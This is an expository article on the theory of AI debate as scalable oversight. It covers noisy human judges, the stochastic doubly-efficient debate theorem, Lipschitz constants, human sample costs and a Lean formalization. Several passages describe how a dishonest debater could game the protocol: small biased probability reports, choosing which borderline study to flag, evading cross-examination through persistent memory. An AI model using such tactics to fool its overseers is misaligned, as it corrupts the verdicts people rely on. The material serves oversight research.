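# Modelling the human judge as a noisy oracle in the theory of AI debate

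## Debate as a computation that consults a human judge

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on tasks too long or difficult for a person to check directly. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about a question, and a human judge decides which of them wins. The hope is that a judge who could not find the answer alone can still recognise it after a capable opponent has had the chance to attack every false step. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the field that studies how weak supervisors can check the work of stronger systems.

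To prove that the correct side wins a debate under given rules, theorists need a mathematical description of the judge. Real judges disagree with one another, change their minds and share prejudices. The simplest models leave all of this out and assume a judge who never varies. Later models let the judge answer at random, or wrongly on some questions. What theorists can prove depends heavily on the kind of judge they assume.

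### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the method as a game. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. One side's win is the other's loss, so developers can train the debaters by having them play against each other. In the paper's small example, one debater recommends Alaska for a vacation and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge follows one line of objection and reply and never sees the full list of considerations. The scheme rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The paper stresses that whether this is true in any given setting is an empirical question.

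For their theoretical result, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. Such an algorithm can solve the class of problems called P on its own. If it judges debates of polynomial length between perfect players, it can solve problems in PSPACE, the much larger class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. The algorithm always gives the same output for the same input, so the proof does not cover a judge whose answers vary. Elsewhere in the paper, they did address human error by discussing belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. They also conceded in a footnote that their debate protocol for simulating a process step by step works only if the process is deterministic.

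### Human judgement as an oracle

Later theory builds on the model in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), which divides the work of the 2018 judge between an *oracle* and a *verifier*. The oracle represents human judgement as a black box that answers a question in one step. Formally, it is a function O that takes a question z, written as a string of l bits, and returns 0 for no or 1 for yes. The verifier is a procedure V that runs the rules and declares the winner. It needs little computation and can consult the oracle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still represent human judgement by a yes-or-no oracle.

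The debaters argue about the result of a *base computation*, a long procedure M that queries the oracle many times. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher plans to search the literature, discard every study with a clear methodological flaw, keep only randomised controlled trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, run the statistical analysis, and look for the sources of disagreement between studies. This plan is M, and the existing literature is its input x. Much of the work is mechanical, but deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes judgement, so M needs a separate query for each study. If M takes T steps, it can query the oracle up to T times.

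An AI system could carry out the plan by predicting what a human expert would have said about each study. Brown-Cohen and Irving point out in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* that nobody has a reason to trust the result without checking those predictions, and checking all of them would require the human labour that the AI system was supposed to save. Debate is a way to certify the result without running M in full.

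Formally, the debaters can also query the oracle, but their queries represent predictions of human answers, which they have learned to make from pre-training and from playing the game. Only the verifier's queries go to an actual person, so only those count as human effort. This assumes that the debaters can predict human judgement very accurately on any question, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may overestimate the power of AI systems.

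Debater A claims that M outputs 1 on input x ("caffeine helps"), and debater B disputes it. The verifier outputs 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. A debate protocol then has to meet two conditions.

- Completeness c: if the claim is true and A follows the protocol, the verifier outputs 1 with probability at least c, whatever B does.
- Soundness s: if the claim is false and B follows the protocol, the verifier outputs 1 with probability at most s, whatever A does.

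The definition requires c to be above one half and s to be below it. A constant gap between them is enough, since one can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. The honest debater must run in polynomial time, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. Both conditions assume that the debater on the correct side plays honestly, so neither applies if both debaters lie. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) object that oversight matters most when one does not know whether any AI model is trustworthy.

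### One question for a judge who never varies

If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, a very short protocol meets both conditions perfectly, with c = 1 and s = 0:

1. Debater A writes out a transcript of the base computation, with one entry for each of the T steps. Where M consults the oracle, the entry is A's prediction of the answer. The last entry is the result.
2. Debater B names one step t that A has supposedly got wrong, together with the earlier entries on which step t depends.
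3. The verifier reads those entries and redoes step t. If the step is an oracle question, the verifier puts that question to the human judge. A wins if entry t is correct, and B wins if it is not.

One question is enough because a transcript that ends in a false result must contain an error. Suppose A claims that caffeine helps, while a faithful run of the plan would conclude that it does not. If every entry followed correctly from the entries it depends on, the first entry would be right, then the second, and so on through to the result. The result is wrong, so at least one entry does not follow. An honest B can run M itself, find such an entry and point to it. If A is honest, the transcript contains no bad entry, and B loses wherever it points.

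The verifier checks a single inference, taking the earlier entries as A wrote them without establishing whether they are true. If A lies about the twelfth study and then reasons correctly from the lie, every later step passes the check, so B must point to the twelfth study itself. The protocol therefore depends on the honest debater's ability to find the flawed step, and it does not handle arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate (the obfuscated arguments problem).

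Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.3 that, up to constant factors, the honest debaters need time T log T, only slightly more than the base computation takes, and the verifier needs time l log T. The number of human answers does not depend on T, and a review needs at most one whether it covers forty studies or forty thousand.

The verifier has too little time to read the whole transcript, so the theorem relies on *cross-examination*, which lets the verifier look up selected entries and lets all parties question separate copies of a debater, none of which can see the others' answers. This is easy to arrange with language models by running several copies or deleting the earlier messages from the model's context. A debater that remembers the earlier questions can invent an answer to fit the current one, whereas a copy that does not know what the verifier asked the others can do no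 better than answer from a single transcript fixed in advance. Guan and colleagues use the same reasoning for a verifier that restores an AI model to a saved state between questions, and they warn that the guarantee fails if the model has access to storage that the restoration does not erase.

Barnes and Christiano (2020) introduced cross-examination to the debate literature in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*. In informal, free-text debates, they had seen dishonest debaters avoid precise answers and steer the exchange away from the weak parts of their case. In Theorem 5.3, cross-examination reduces how much the verifier has to read. A protocol without it can also use a constant number of questions to the human judge. In that protocol, A describes the complete state of the computation at its midpoint, B says which half contains the error, and the two continue halving until a single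 step remains. However, the verifier has to read all those descriptions, so its running time grows with the memory that M uses.

### Why the judge stays a black box

Researchers can question a human rater but cannot write the rater down as a program and inspect the code. A useful theorem about debate must therefore hold whatever function the oracle is. Complexity theorists say that such a theorem *relativizes*.

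This requirement rules out using the best-known results about checking a powerful machine's work. In an interactive proof, a single untrusted prover tries to convince a polynomial-time verifier that a statement is true. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that every problem in PSPACE has such a proof, so a second debater would be unnecessary if the theorem applied here. But its proof translates the problem's logical formula into a polynomial and tests that polynomial at random points, where the variables take values other than 0 and 1. If part of the formula is a human judgement, the verifier would need the judge's answer to a question whose bits are numbers like 17, and no such question exists. Fortnow, in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, argued that the interactive-proof results fail to relativize because they depend on this algebraic structure.

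*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) showed that IP and PSPACE differ for almost all oracles, so a cleverer proof could not extend IP = PSPACE to oracles in general. The argument uses the task of deciding whether the oracle answers yes to an odd number of questions of length n. A machine with little memory but unlimited time can go through all 2ⁿ questions. A polynomial-time verifier can ask only a tiny share of them, so for nearly every oracle there is some question q that it asks with probability at most 1/3. Changing only the oracle's answer to q flips the correct answer to the task. The prover can carry on as before, and the verifier notices a difference only if it asks q, so its chance of accepting falls by at most 1/3. If it accepted the true claim with probability above 2/3, it now accepts a false one with probability above 1/3, which the definition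 of an interactive proof forbids.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) give the intuition in *How to Avoid Debate*. If the output depends on every oracle answer, a verifier with only one prover would have to check every answer. Limiting the prover's computing power does not solve this problem. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that no succinct argument, interactive or non-interactive, exists for computations that query a random oracle, even if it only has to be secure against cheating provers with bounded resources.

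Two competing debaters can solve the odd-or-even task if they have time to go through all the questions. A lists every answer with a running tally, and if the final tally is wrong, B points to the false answer or the faulty addition. The verifier no longer has to find the one decisive question among 2ⁿ, because B has a motive to find it. The argument uses no algebra, and all it assumes about the oracle is that it answers a given question the same way each time.

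### A judge who answers at random

Human raters do not always give the same answer to the same question. If a hundred of them judge one borderline study, perhaps three quarters will call it clearly flawed. To capture this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a *stochastic oracle*, which answers yes to each question z with a fixed probability p(z), independently each time it is asked.

The one-question protocol fails when raters can disagree. Suppose A honestly writes "flawed" next to a study for which p(z) is 3/4. If B points to that study, the verifier asks one rater, who disagrees with A one time in four, and A then loses. A dishonest B will look for the study on which opinion is most evenly split. The remedy is for A to state the probability instead of the answer. In the caffeine example, A writes 3/4, and if B challenges the figure, the verifier sends the study to multiple raters. A wins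 if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

Repeating the question removes *random error*, the scatter of replies around the question's own probability. With p(z) = 3/4, the share of yes answers among a hundred raters typically misses the true figure by about four percentage points, and among ten thousand by less than half a point. *Systematic error* is an answer that stays wrong however often one asks. If the study is sound and three quarters of raters misread its design in the same way, asking more raters only gives a more precise estimate of that 75 percent. Taking a majority vote makes matters worse, because a single rater is right a quarter of the time and the majority of a large panel is almost never right. Irving and colleagues suggested majority voting as a possible cure for belief bias. It would help where judges have different prejudices but do harm where most of them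 share one.

In the stochastic model, though, the oracle's own probabilities define the correct answer, so the misread study does not count as an error. The correct answer is yes if M, run in full with every question put to the oracle, outputs 1 with probability above 2/3, and no if that probability is below 1/3. The model excludes computations that fall in between, such as a literature review that reaches each verdict about half the time, because they have no correct answer. The definition does not depend on any facts about caffeine or the quality of the studies. A proof of completeness and soundness therefore shows that debate reproduces, with a small fraction of the work, the verdict of an exhaustive human review, including any mistakes the reviewers would reliably make. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle is likely to be flawed in practice. They regard allowing random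 answers as only partly addressing this problem, and they leave open what happens if the oracle is simply wrong on some questions.

Random error alone is a concern in a long computation. If a result depends on every one of its human answers and each is right 99 percent of the time, the chance that all are right is about 37 percent for a hundred answers and about 1 in 23,000 for a thousand. A debate puts far fewer questions to people, so these odds do not apply directly. But the debaters choose which question the judge faces, and errors in A's stated probabilities may each be too small to detect but together change the result. The stochastic protocol addresses this second danger with an extra assumption called the Lipschitz condition. The question is whether the chance of a wrong verdict grows with T if every human answer is a little unreliable.

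## Doubly-efficient debate with a judge who answers at random

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove in Theorem 6.2 that, for a large class of base computations, the correct side wins at least three debates in five, however large T is. In their protocol, the debaters report probabilities and draw the answers at random. The number of human answers does not depend on T either, but in a typical case the published constants put it at about 20 million.

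The theorem covers computations whose results do not react too strongly to small changes in the oracle. Let p(z) be the probability that a rater answers yes to question z, and let O′ be any other oracle, with probabilities p′(z). M is *K-Lipschitz* at O if, for every input x,

|P[M with O outputs 1] − P[M with O′ outputs 1]| < K · max |p(z) − p′(z)|,

where the maximum runs over all questions z. With K = 1, shifting every rater probability by up to one percentage point changes M's chance of a yes by less than one point. Averages of many answers tend to have a small K, whereas a test of whether the number of yes answers is odd can have a K of order T.

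### The protocol, round by round

The debaters and the verifier all know the plan M, its input x and the constant K. They set d = 150K, rounded up, and this number fixes how precise every figure in the debate has to be. A claims that M outputs yes with probability at least 2/3, and B disputes it. The debate then builds a transcript of M one bit at a time, over T rounds. In round t:

1. A reports a probability p̂ₜ that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits on which it depends. If the step is mechanical, the honest report is 0 or 1. If it is a question for the judge, the honest report is the share of raters who would say yes.
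2. The debaters flip a coin together. A copy of A and a copy of B each supply a number between 0 and 1, and neither sees the other's. Adding the two numbers and dropping the whole-number part gives zₜ.
3. The next bit, aₜ, is 1 if zₜ is at most p̂ₜ, and 0 otherwise.
4. B either lets the round stand or aborts the debate, which amounts to a challenge to p̂ₜ.

If B never aborts, the last bit is the verdict and no human answers any questions. If B aborts in round t, the verifier checks only that round. It asks r = 192d² log 100 raters (natural log) that round's question and computes the share who say yes. A wins if this share differs from p̂ₜ by less than 1/(4d), and otherwise B wins. If the round is a mechanical step, the verifier redoes the step instead of asking raters.

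Suppose that in the caffeine review the next bit records whether a rater finds a clear flaw in a certain study. A reports 0.75. The copies supply 0.62 and 0.85, which sum to 1.47, so zₜ is 0.47. This is below 0.75, so the bit is 1 and the review drops the study. If B thinks only 70 percent of raters would see the flaw, B aborts. With K = 1, A then wins if the share of raters who see it is within a sixth of a percentage point of 75 percent.

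Without the joint coin flip, A could cheat while reporting every probability correctly. A borderline study can legitimately come out either way, so A could record "flawed" for every borderline study that found no benefit from caffeine and "sound" for every one that found a benefit. The joint flip removes that choice. If either debater's number is uniformly random, zₜ is too, whatever number the other supplies. A could bias the result only by choosing its number after seeing B's, and cross-examination prevents this.

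B sees the bit before deciding whether to abort, so a dishonest B can wait for an unlucky draw and then challenge an honestly reported probability. This rarely works, because the verifier tests that probability without using the bit.

### What the theorem guarantees

The protocol has completeness 3/5, meaning that if M outputs yes with probability above 2/3, an honest A wins at least 60 percent of the time against any opponent. It has soundness 2/5, meaning that if M outputs yes with probability below 1/3, a dishonest A wins at most 40 percent of the time against an honest B. The verifier needs on the order of K² human answers and runs in time of order K² + l log T, where l is the length of a question. The honest debaters run in time of order K²T log T.

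A 60 percent chance of the right verdict is too low for an important decision, but repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises it. By a standard bound, the majority verdict of about 230 independent debates is wrong at most 1 percent of the time.

For training, a modest advantage per debate may be enough. Whichever debater has the correct answer can win at least 60 percent of the time by playing honestly, so training the debaters against each other rewards honesty on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose to collect human answers only during training. Afterwards the debate still takes place, but users accept A's output unless B aborts. The safety of the deployed system therefore depends on whether training produced a B that notices errors.

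The guarantee also covers plans that the AI system writes itself. In Theorem 7.2, the researcher asks only whether caffeine improves learning. A then supplies a *witness*, which is a plan for answering the question together with a step-by-step justification. M now checks each step of the justification and then carries out the plan, and the debate runs on M as before, with the same completeness, soundness and resource bounds. The theorem applies only if people could, with enough time, check the whole argument themselves.

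### How the proof absorbs small misreports

Suppose A reports 75.1 percent for a study when the true share is 75. The coin flip then produces a 1 with probability 0.751, as it would if raters said yes 75.1 percent of the time. An unchallenged debate with small misreports is therefore equivalent to running M correctly with a slightly different oracle O′. If every misreport is smaller than 1/d, the Lipschitz condition limits their combined effect on the result to K/d, which is at most 1/150. This limit holds even if A makes a million such misreports, all in its own favour.

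The rest of the proof uses a series of spaced thresholds, all multiples of 1/(8d), to show that challenges succeed against larger misreports and fail against honest reports.

| Distance from the truth or between two figures | Value at K = 1 (percentage points) | Role in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(8d) | 0.083 | Largest error in an honest debater's estimate, or in the verifier's sample, that the argument allows for |
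| 1/(4d) | 0.167 | The verifier rejects A's report if the sample differs from it by this much |
| 3/(8d) | 0.250 | A challenge to a report this far from the truth nearly always succeeds |
| 1/(2d) | 0.333 | An honest B aborts if its own estimate differs from A's report by this much |
| 3/(4d) | 0.500 | An honest B nearly always aborts if A's report is this far from the truth |
| 1/d | 0.667 | Upper limit on the difference between the altered oracle and the real one |

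Take completeness, where A is honest. A's report and the verifier's sample are each within 1/(8d) of the true share, barring bad luck, so they are within 1/(4d) of each other and A survives a challenge at least 98 percent of the time. A dishonest B therefore gains from aborting only when A was already more than 98 percent likely to win. To account for this, the proof compares the debate with a modified computation M′, which runs M and then turns a final yes into a no one time in fifty. M′ never outputs yes with probability above 49/50, so an abort cannot leave A worse off than M′ would. Working backwards from the last round to the first, Brown-Cohen and colleagues obtain

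P[A wins] ≥ (49/50) · (2/3 − 1/150) · (1 − 1/(50T))ᵀ.

The factor 49/50 accounts for a challenge that goes wrong by chance, and the term 1/150 accounts for the altered oracle. The last factor accounts for the possibility that A misjudges a probability in one of the T rounds. This factor is never below 49/50, however long the debate is, so the product is at least about 0.634, which is above 3/5.

For soundness, A is dishonest and B is honest. The bound is a sum:

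P[A wins] ≤ 1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5.

M outputs yes with probability below 1/3. Small misreports can add 1/150 to this. A large misreport by A can succeed if B misses it or if the verifier's sample happens to support it, and 1/25 covers both cases. The final 1/50 allows for false alarms, in which B misjudges an acceptable report, aborts and loses.

The debaters' sample sizes depend on T and the judge's does not. An honest debater estimates each probability by querying the oracle R = 192d² log(100T) times and taking the average. The proof uses a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a sample share can stray from the true probability p. For a sample of size N,

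P[|share − p| ≥ s] < 2 exp(−s²N/3).

With s = 1/(8d) and N = R, the exponent is −log(100T), so the chance of a bad estimate is below 2/(100T) = 1/(50T). A bad estimate in any of the T rounds could make the debater lose, but the chances over all rounds add up to at most 1/50. The verifier tests at most one figure per debate, and a 1/50 chance of failure is acceptable for a single test, so log 100 replaces log(100T).

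The extra computation for the debaters is mild because the chance of a bad estimate falls exponentially with the number of queries. At K = 1, every additional ten million queries make a bad estimate ten times less likely. A debater needs about 50 million queries per round for a debate of a thousand rounds and about 80 million for one of a million rounds, and none of these queries goes to a person.

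### Twenty million answers to one question

The judge's sample, however, has to come from real people. At K = 1, d is 150 and the formula 192d² log 100 gives a sample of about 19.9 million answers to a single question. At K = 2 the figure is 80 million, and at K = 10 it is 2 billion. If all 230 repetitions ended in a challenge, the total at K = 1 would be about 4.6 billion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in their slides for the machine-learning conference ICML, summarise the result as needing "Only O(1) queries to human judgement" for any problem solvable by a probabilistic algorithm in time T. The slide leaves out K, and the statement is true only if K stays constant as T grows. The notation O(1) also hides the 20 million. Asymptotically, the protocol saves human effort whenever K grows more slowly than the square root of T. With the published constants and K = 1, a challenged debate uses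 fewer answers than one full run of M only if M asks more than 20 million questions. In a review of 40,000 studies, having one person judge each study would take 40,000 answers, about a five-hundredth of what the debate might need.

These constants are chosen to make the proof work and are far from the smallest possible. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper bound of the same type, replaces exp(−s²N/3) with exp(−2s²N), which cuts the sample to a sixth, about 3.3 million answers at K = 1. The allowance of 1/150 for the altered oracle is also stricter than necessary. With d = 15K instead of 150K, the same argument gives completeness of at least 0.57 and soundness of 0.46, and the sample shrinks by another factor of a hundred, to about 33,000.

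An even smaller sample would be enough if the debaters knew every rater probability exactly. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 920 answers put the sample share within 0.05 of the true one, with a 2 percent chance of failure. Suppose the verifier rejects any report that differs from the sample by 0.05 or more, and B challenges only reports that are wrong by at least 0.1. At K = 1, the misreports that B lets pass can then raise the chance of a false yes by at most 0.1. A true claim wins at least 65 percent of the time and a false one less than 45 percent. A panel of 920 is expensive but possible, at least for questions that do not require rare expertise. But the sample size still grows on the order of K², and at K = 10 the same calculation gives 92,000 answers.

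### How accurately the debaters must predict the judge

The reduction from 20 million answers to 920 depends on perfect debaters, and the published protocol already requires them to be very accurate. An honest debater has to predict the share of raters who would say yes to within 1/(8d), or about 0.08 percentage points at K = 1. If raters would see a flaw in a study 75.3 percent of the time and A honestly reports 75 percent, A loses the challenge almost every time. This is because the share in a sample of 20 million answers typically differs from the true share by only a hundredth of a point, while A's error is 0.3 points.

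Good average accuracy does not help, because B chooses which figure the verifier tests. Suppose A predicts the raters perfectly on 999 studies and is off by half a point on one. A dishonest B that knows which study that is can abort there and win.

In the formal model, an honest debater reaches the required accuracy by querying the true oracle tens of millions of times. An AI system that simulates raters can't query that oracle. If its simulated raters see a flaw 77 percent of the time and real raters see it 75 percent of the time, running the simulation 50 million times gives a very precise estimate of 77 percent, which is still two points too high.

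Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise the open question of whether debate can still work if the debaters have access only to an approximately correct oracle. Looser thresholds can allow for small errors. Let η be the largest error in either debater's predictions, and suppose the verifier can question as many raters as it likes. The verifier must accept reports that are wrong by η, or an honest A could lose. B's own estimate may also be off by η, so B can be sure of winning a challenge only if A's report is more than 2η from that estimate. Misreports of up to 3η can therefore pass. They can change the result by up to 3Kη, which has to stay below 1/6, the distance from 1/3 to 1/2. The debaters' errors must therefore be smaller than 1/(18K), or about 5.6 percentage points at K = 1 and half a point at K = 10. Errors of a few points may be realistic for familiar questions, but a debater would have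 to meet the limit on every question an opponent might pick.

A weaker notion of accuracy requires only that predicted answers be indistinguishable from real ones under a given set of tests. Irving (2025), in *Outcome indistinguishability*, announced a machine-checked proof of a result of this kind by Dwork and colleagues, intended for use in later theory on AI safety. For yes-or-no answers, it shows that some predictor of size on the order of 1/ε² can match the real answers to within ε on every test in the set. However, the tests measure average behaviour over a distribution of questions, so such a predictor can still be badly wrong about one study, and B can choose that study in the stochastic protocol.

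### When the debaters have to learn the judge

Even if a strategy that predicts accurately exists, training has to find it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that earlier theory analyses debaters who already know the judge, and they model debaters who do not. In each of T debates, one debater predicts the answer to a new question and defends it, the other replies, and the judge returns a yes-or-no verdict. The debaters know only that the judge belongs to a given set of candidates. For each candidate, the correct answer to a question is the one that the proposing debater can defend before that judge against every possible reply. A prediction is a mistake if it differs from the real judge's correct answer, and the debaters never find out directly whether they have made one.

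The results show that the knowledge Theorem 6.2 assumes can be hard to acquire, partly because the debaters compete. They do not settle whether the stochastic protocol works with an approximate oracle, because the judge in this model is a fixed function and the debaters do not report probabilities.

In one example, the judge's verdict on a special question always reveals the correct answer, whatever the debaters argue. On all other questions the correct answer is no, but the debater who proposes it is certain to win only by guessing which of two arguments the judge will accept. A proposer that minimises its worst-case losses cannot avoid losing half of those debates. Losing half of the debates on the special question too would not make its worst case any worse, so it may keep guessing that answer at random forever. If the special question comes up in all T debates, the debaters make T/2 mistakes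 on average. Debaters who cooperate to learn how the judge decides make at most one, because they learn the answer from the first verdict. Lechner and colleagues conclude that training with cooperating agents deserves more attention. The example is deliberately contrived, so it proves that competition can block learning but does not show how often this happens.

Wrong verdicts make learning harder still. Let D be the smallest number of mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee with a deterministic strategy when every verdict is right. Lechner and colleagues prove that if k verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to kD. Their construction hides one winning argument among 4D possible arguments. The debaters try two in each debate, so they can test them all in 2D debates, making D mistakes. If the judge wrongly answers no the first k times the winning argument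 appears, the debaters cannot rule out any argument until they have tried it more than k times. With D = 100 and ten wrong verdicts, they make about a thousand mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each prediction, the learner can limit the extra mistakes from k wrong labels to about k, plus terms that grow more slowly.

A matching upper limit holds for any set of candidate judges with finite D, because cooperating debaters have a randomised strategy that makes at most 16kD mistakes on average. So the number of mistakes stays bounded as debates accumulate if the number of wrong verdicts is fixed, but it may grow without bound if a constant fraction of verdicts is wrong.

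Another of their examples shows how judge errors in a constant fraction of debates can stop the debaters from learning the correct answer. Each debater chooses between two arguments, and the judge reaches the correct verdict for three of the four combinations. All questions have the same correct answer, so the debaters can argue at random and follow the majority of past verdicts. With a reliable judge, they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many debates there are. Now suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict in a randomly chosen third of the debates, whatever the arguments. The correct answer then comes up in 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 of the verdicts, so the verdicts carry no information and the debaters can do no better than guess.

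Learning stops in this example because the errors always favour the wrong answer. If each verdict instead flipped independently with probability 1/3, the correct answer would still come up in 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1/3, or about 58 percent, of the verdicts. Learning would be slower than with no flips, but the majority would eventually be right, and the expected number of mistakes would stay bounded.

### The machine-checked version

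Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a proof of Theorem 6.2 in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. The code is in the public repository google-deepmind/debate. Irving (2023) announced the proof in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, describing the theorem as fairly simple and the work as a useful exercise in learning Lean.

The protocol in the code differs slightly from the one in the paper. In the code, Bob (debater B) accepts or rejects Alice's probability before the random draw, whereas in the paper, B sees the bit first. The draw is also built into the code's protocol instead of being computed from numbers that the two debaters supply. The Lean proof therefore does not check that the joint coin flip is fair, although the argument for that is short. The numerical constants differ as well, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise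 readers in doubt to trust the Lean ones.

According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the project's page in the Lean package index Reservoir, the computer-checked proof establishes correctness and counts the oracle queries that each party makes. It does not cover memory or the time spent on anything other than queries. It uses a slightly weaker Lipschitz condition, in which only the altered oracle varies, so the theorem is slightly stronger. The announcement gives "completeness 3/5 and soundness 3/5", and Irving explained that both numbers are success probabilities and only need to exceed 1/2. Soundness 3/5 means that an honest B defeats a false claim with probability at least 3/5, so the false claim wins with probability at most 2/5.

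The code and the paper's proof distinguish questions differently, which has mathematical consequences. In the code, the players receive the whole string of bits drawn so far at every step, so each point in a debate counts as a separate question. The paper's proof treats a question as the same wherever it appears, and its altered oracle has to give that question a single probability. But the protocol doesn't require A to report the same probability each time, which leaves a gap in the proof when M asks a question repeatedly.

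Suppose M asks the judge the same question four million times, and the judge is equally likely to answer yes or no each time. M outputs yes if the first two million answers contain at least 2,000 more yeses than the last two million. In a faithful run this happens about 2 percent of the time, and it would be no more likely if the judge's probability of answering yes were fixed at any other value, so K = 1 easily satisfies the paper's definition. A dishonest A can report this probability as 50.2 percent throughout the first half and 49.8 percent throughout the second. Each report is only 0.2 percentage points from the truth, so an honest B has no reason to abort. The first half now has an expected lead of 8,000 yeses, and A wins nearly every time.

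If each point in the run counts as a separate question, the definition of K covers such shifting reports. In the example, moving the probabilities by only 0.07, up in the first half and down in the second, raises the chance of a yes from about 2 percent to about 79 percent. K is then about 1,100, and the protocol requires correspondingly precise figures. The theorem still holds in this form, but once A can vary its reports from round to round, a plan that looks stable when raters' opinions are fixed may have a much larger K and so need far more human answers.

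## How small errors add up: the Lipschitz condition

A stochastic debate saves human effort only if the Lipschitz constant K stays well below √T. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give only one general limit on K, which is that it never exceeds order T. The size of K for a given plan depends on how the plan combines the judge's answers and how much raters agree about them.

### What the definition compares

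Under Definition 6.1, if replacing the real oracle O with an altered oracle O′ changes the probability of a yes by at most ε on every question, M's probability of answering yes changes by less than Kε.

K never has to exceed T. Suppose both oracles answer each question using the same random number between 0 and 1, and each says yes if the number is below its own probability. They then differ on each question with probability at most ε, and the chance that they ever differ over T questions is at most Tε. If they never differ, the two runs are identical, so M's chance of a yes changes by at most Tε. K can also be much smaller than T. If M picks one of its T questions at random and outputs the answer, raising every probability by one percentage point raises M's chance of a yes by the same amount, so K is essentially 1.

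K depends on the raters as well as the plan, because the definition measures changes from a particular oracle O. But O is a black box, and Theorem 6.2 takes K as given and provides no way to measure it. Someone who does not know how raters divide on each question has to either use a value of K that holds for every possible division or risk setting the tolerances too loosely.

### A contract with a thousand clauses

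Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivate their work with the drafting of laws and contracts, where every passage has to be right. A single misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions of dollars. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, by Brown-Cohen and Irving, adds the case of Robert Moses, who drafted New York State laws but held no elected office. Legislators passed these laws without knowing how much power a few key phrases gave him.

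For example, M might check a contract with 1,000 clauses by showing each clause to one rater and outputting yes only if all 1,000 answers are yes. If raters are certain to approve every clause, M always outputs yes. If the probability of approval falls to 99.9 percent per clause, M outputs yes with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. A shift of 0.001 in the probability of each answer therefore moves the probability that M outputs yes by 0.63. For much smaller shifts ε, that probability moves by almost exactly 1,000ε, so K is 1,000. In general, a chain of T answers that must all be yes has K = T.

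Theorem 6.2 then does not reduce the number of human answers needed. K² is a million, and with the published constants one challenge could take 20 trillion answers, while running M in full takes 1,000.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that if small errors in the raters' probabilities can overturn a result, it is "in some sense not meaningful" to compute that result accurately. Their example is the XOR of n answers, which is 1 if the number of yeses is odd. An error about one member of the population reverses it. The argument partly applies to the contract too. If raters approve a good clause 99 percent of the time, M rejects nearly every good contract, so a debate that reproduced M's verdict would be worthless. But it is still meaningful to ask whether every clause is sound, and a client would want to know. The problem is that the plan relies on a single rater for each clause.

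### Majority votes

Now suppose M asks 1,001 different questions and outputs the majority answer. A shift in all the probabilities has its largest effect when raters divide evenly on every question, and K is then about √(2T/π), or 25. The theorem defines no correct answer for an exactly even split. The nearest point where it defines one is where M has a two-thirds chance of outputting yes. The raters' probability of yes is about 50.7 percent there, and K is still between 24 and 25.

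K² is then about 0.64T, so the number of human answers grows in proportion to T, as it does in a full run. But because of its much larger constants, the published protocol needs nearly 13 million times as many answers as the full run at every T. Even the version with perfect debaters, which needs about 920 answers at K = 1, would need almost 600 times as many as the full run.

A very small lie can change the result. If the true probability is 49.3 percent for every question, the correct answer is no. Debater A would double its chance of a yes from one third to two thirds by reporting 50.7 percent each time. The verifier would need more than 20,000 answers to the challenged question to tell 49.3 percent from 50.7 percent with a 2 percent chance of error either way, whereas the full run needs only 1,001 answers in total.

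The same vote is much more stable if raters say yes 90 percent of the time. The probabilities have to fall to around 50 percent, a shift of 0.4, to overturn it. The result can change by at most 1, so K is at most about 1/0.4 = 2.5, whatever T is. With 1,001 questions, K is about 2.3.

| How M combines the answers | How raters divide | K for T questions | K at T ≈ 1,000 | K² at T ≈ 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
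| Output one answer picked at random | Any | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority vote | 90 percent yes | At most about 2.5 | 2.3 | 5 |
| Majority vote | Close to 50 percent | √(2T/π) | 25 | 640 |
| Every answer must be yes | Almost unanimous | T | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| The number of yeses must be odd | Almost unanimous | T | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

With the published constants, a challenge uses fewer answers than a full run only if K is below about √T/4,460. For the stable vote, where K = 2.5, the plan must have more than 124 million questions to meet this condition. For a plan with a billion questions, K can be up to about 7.

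### Adding up the influences

These values all come from the *influence* of individual answers. An answer is *pivotal* in a given run if flipping it, and no other answer, would change the result. Its influence is the probability that it is pivotal. Suppose that M is *monotone*, meaning that changing an answer from no to yes never changes M's output from yes to no. Raising one answer's probability of being yes by a small ε changes the output only if that answer switches to yes, which has probability ε, and is pivotal. The chance that M outputs yes therefore rises by ε times the answer's influence.

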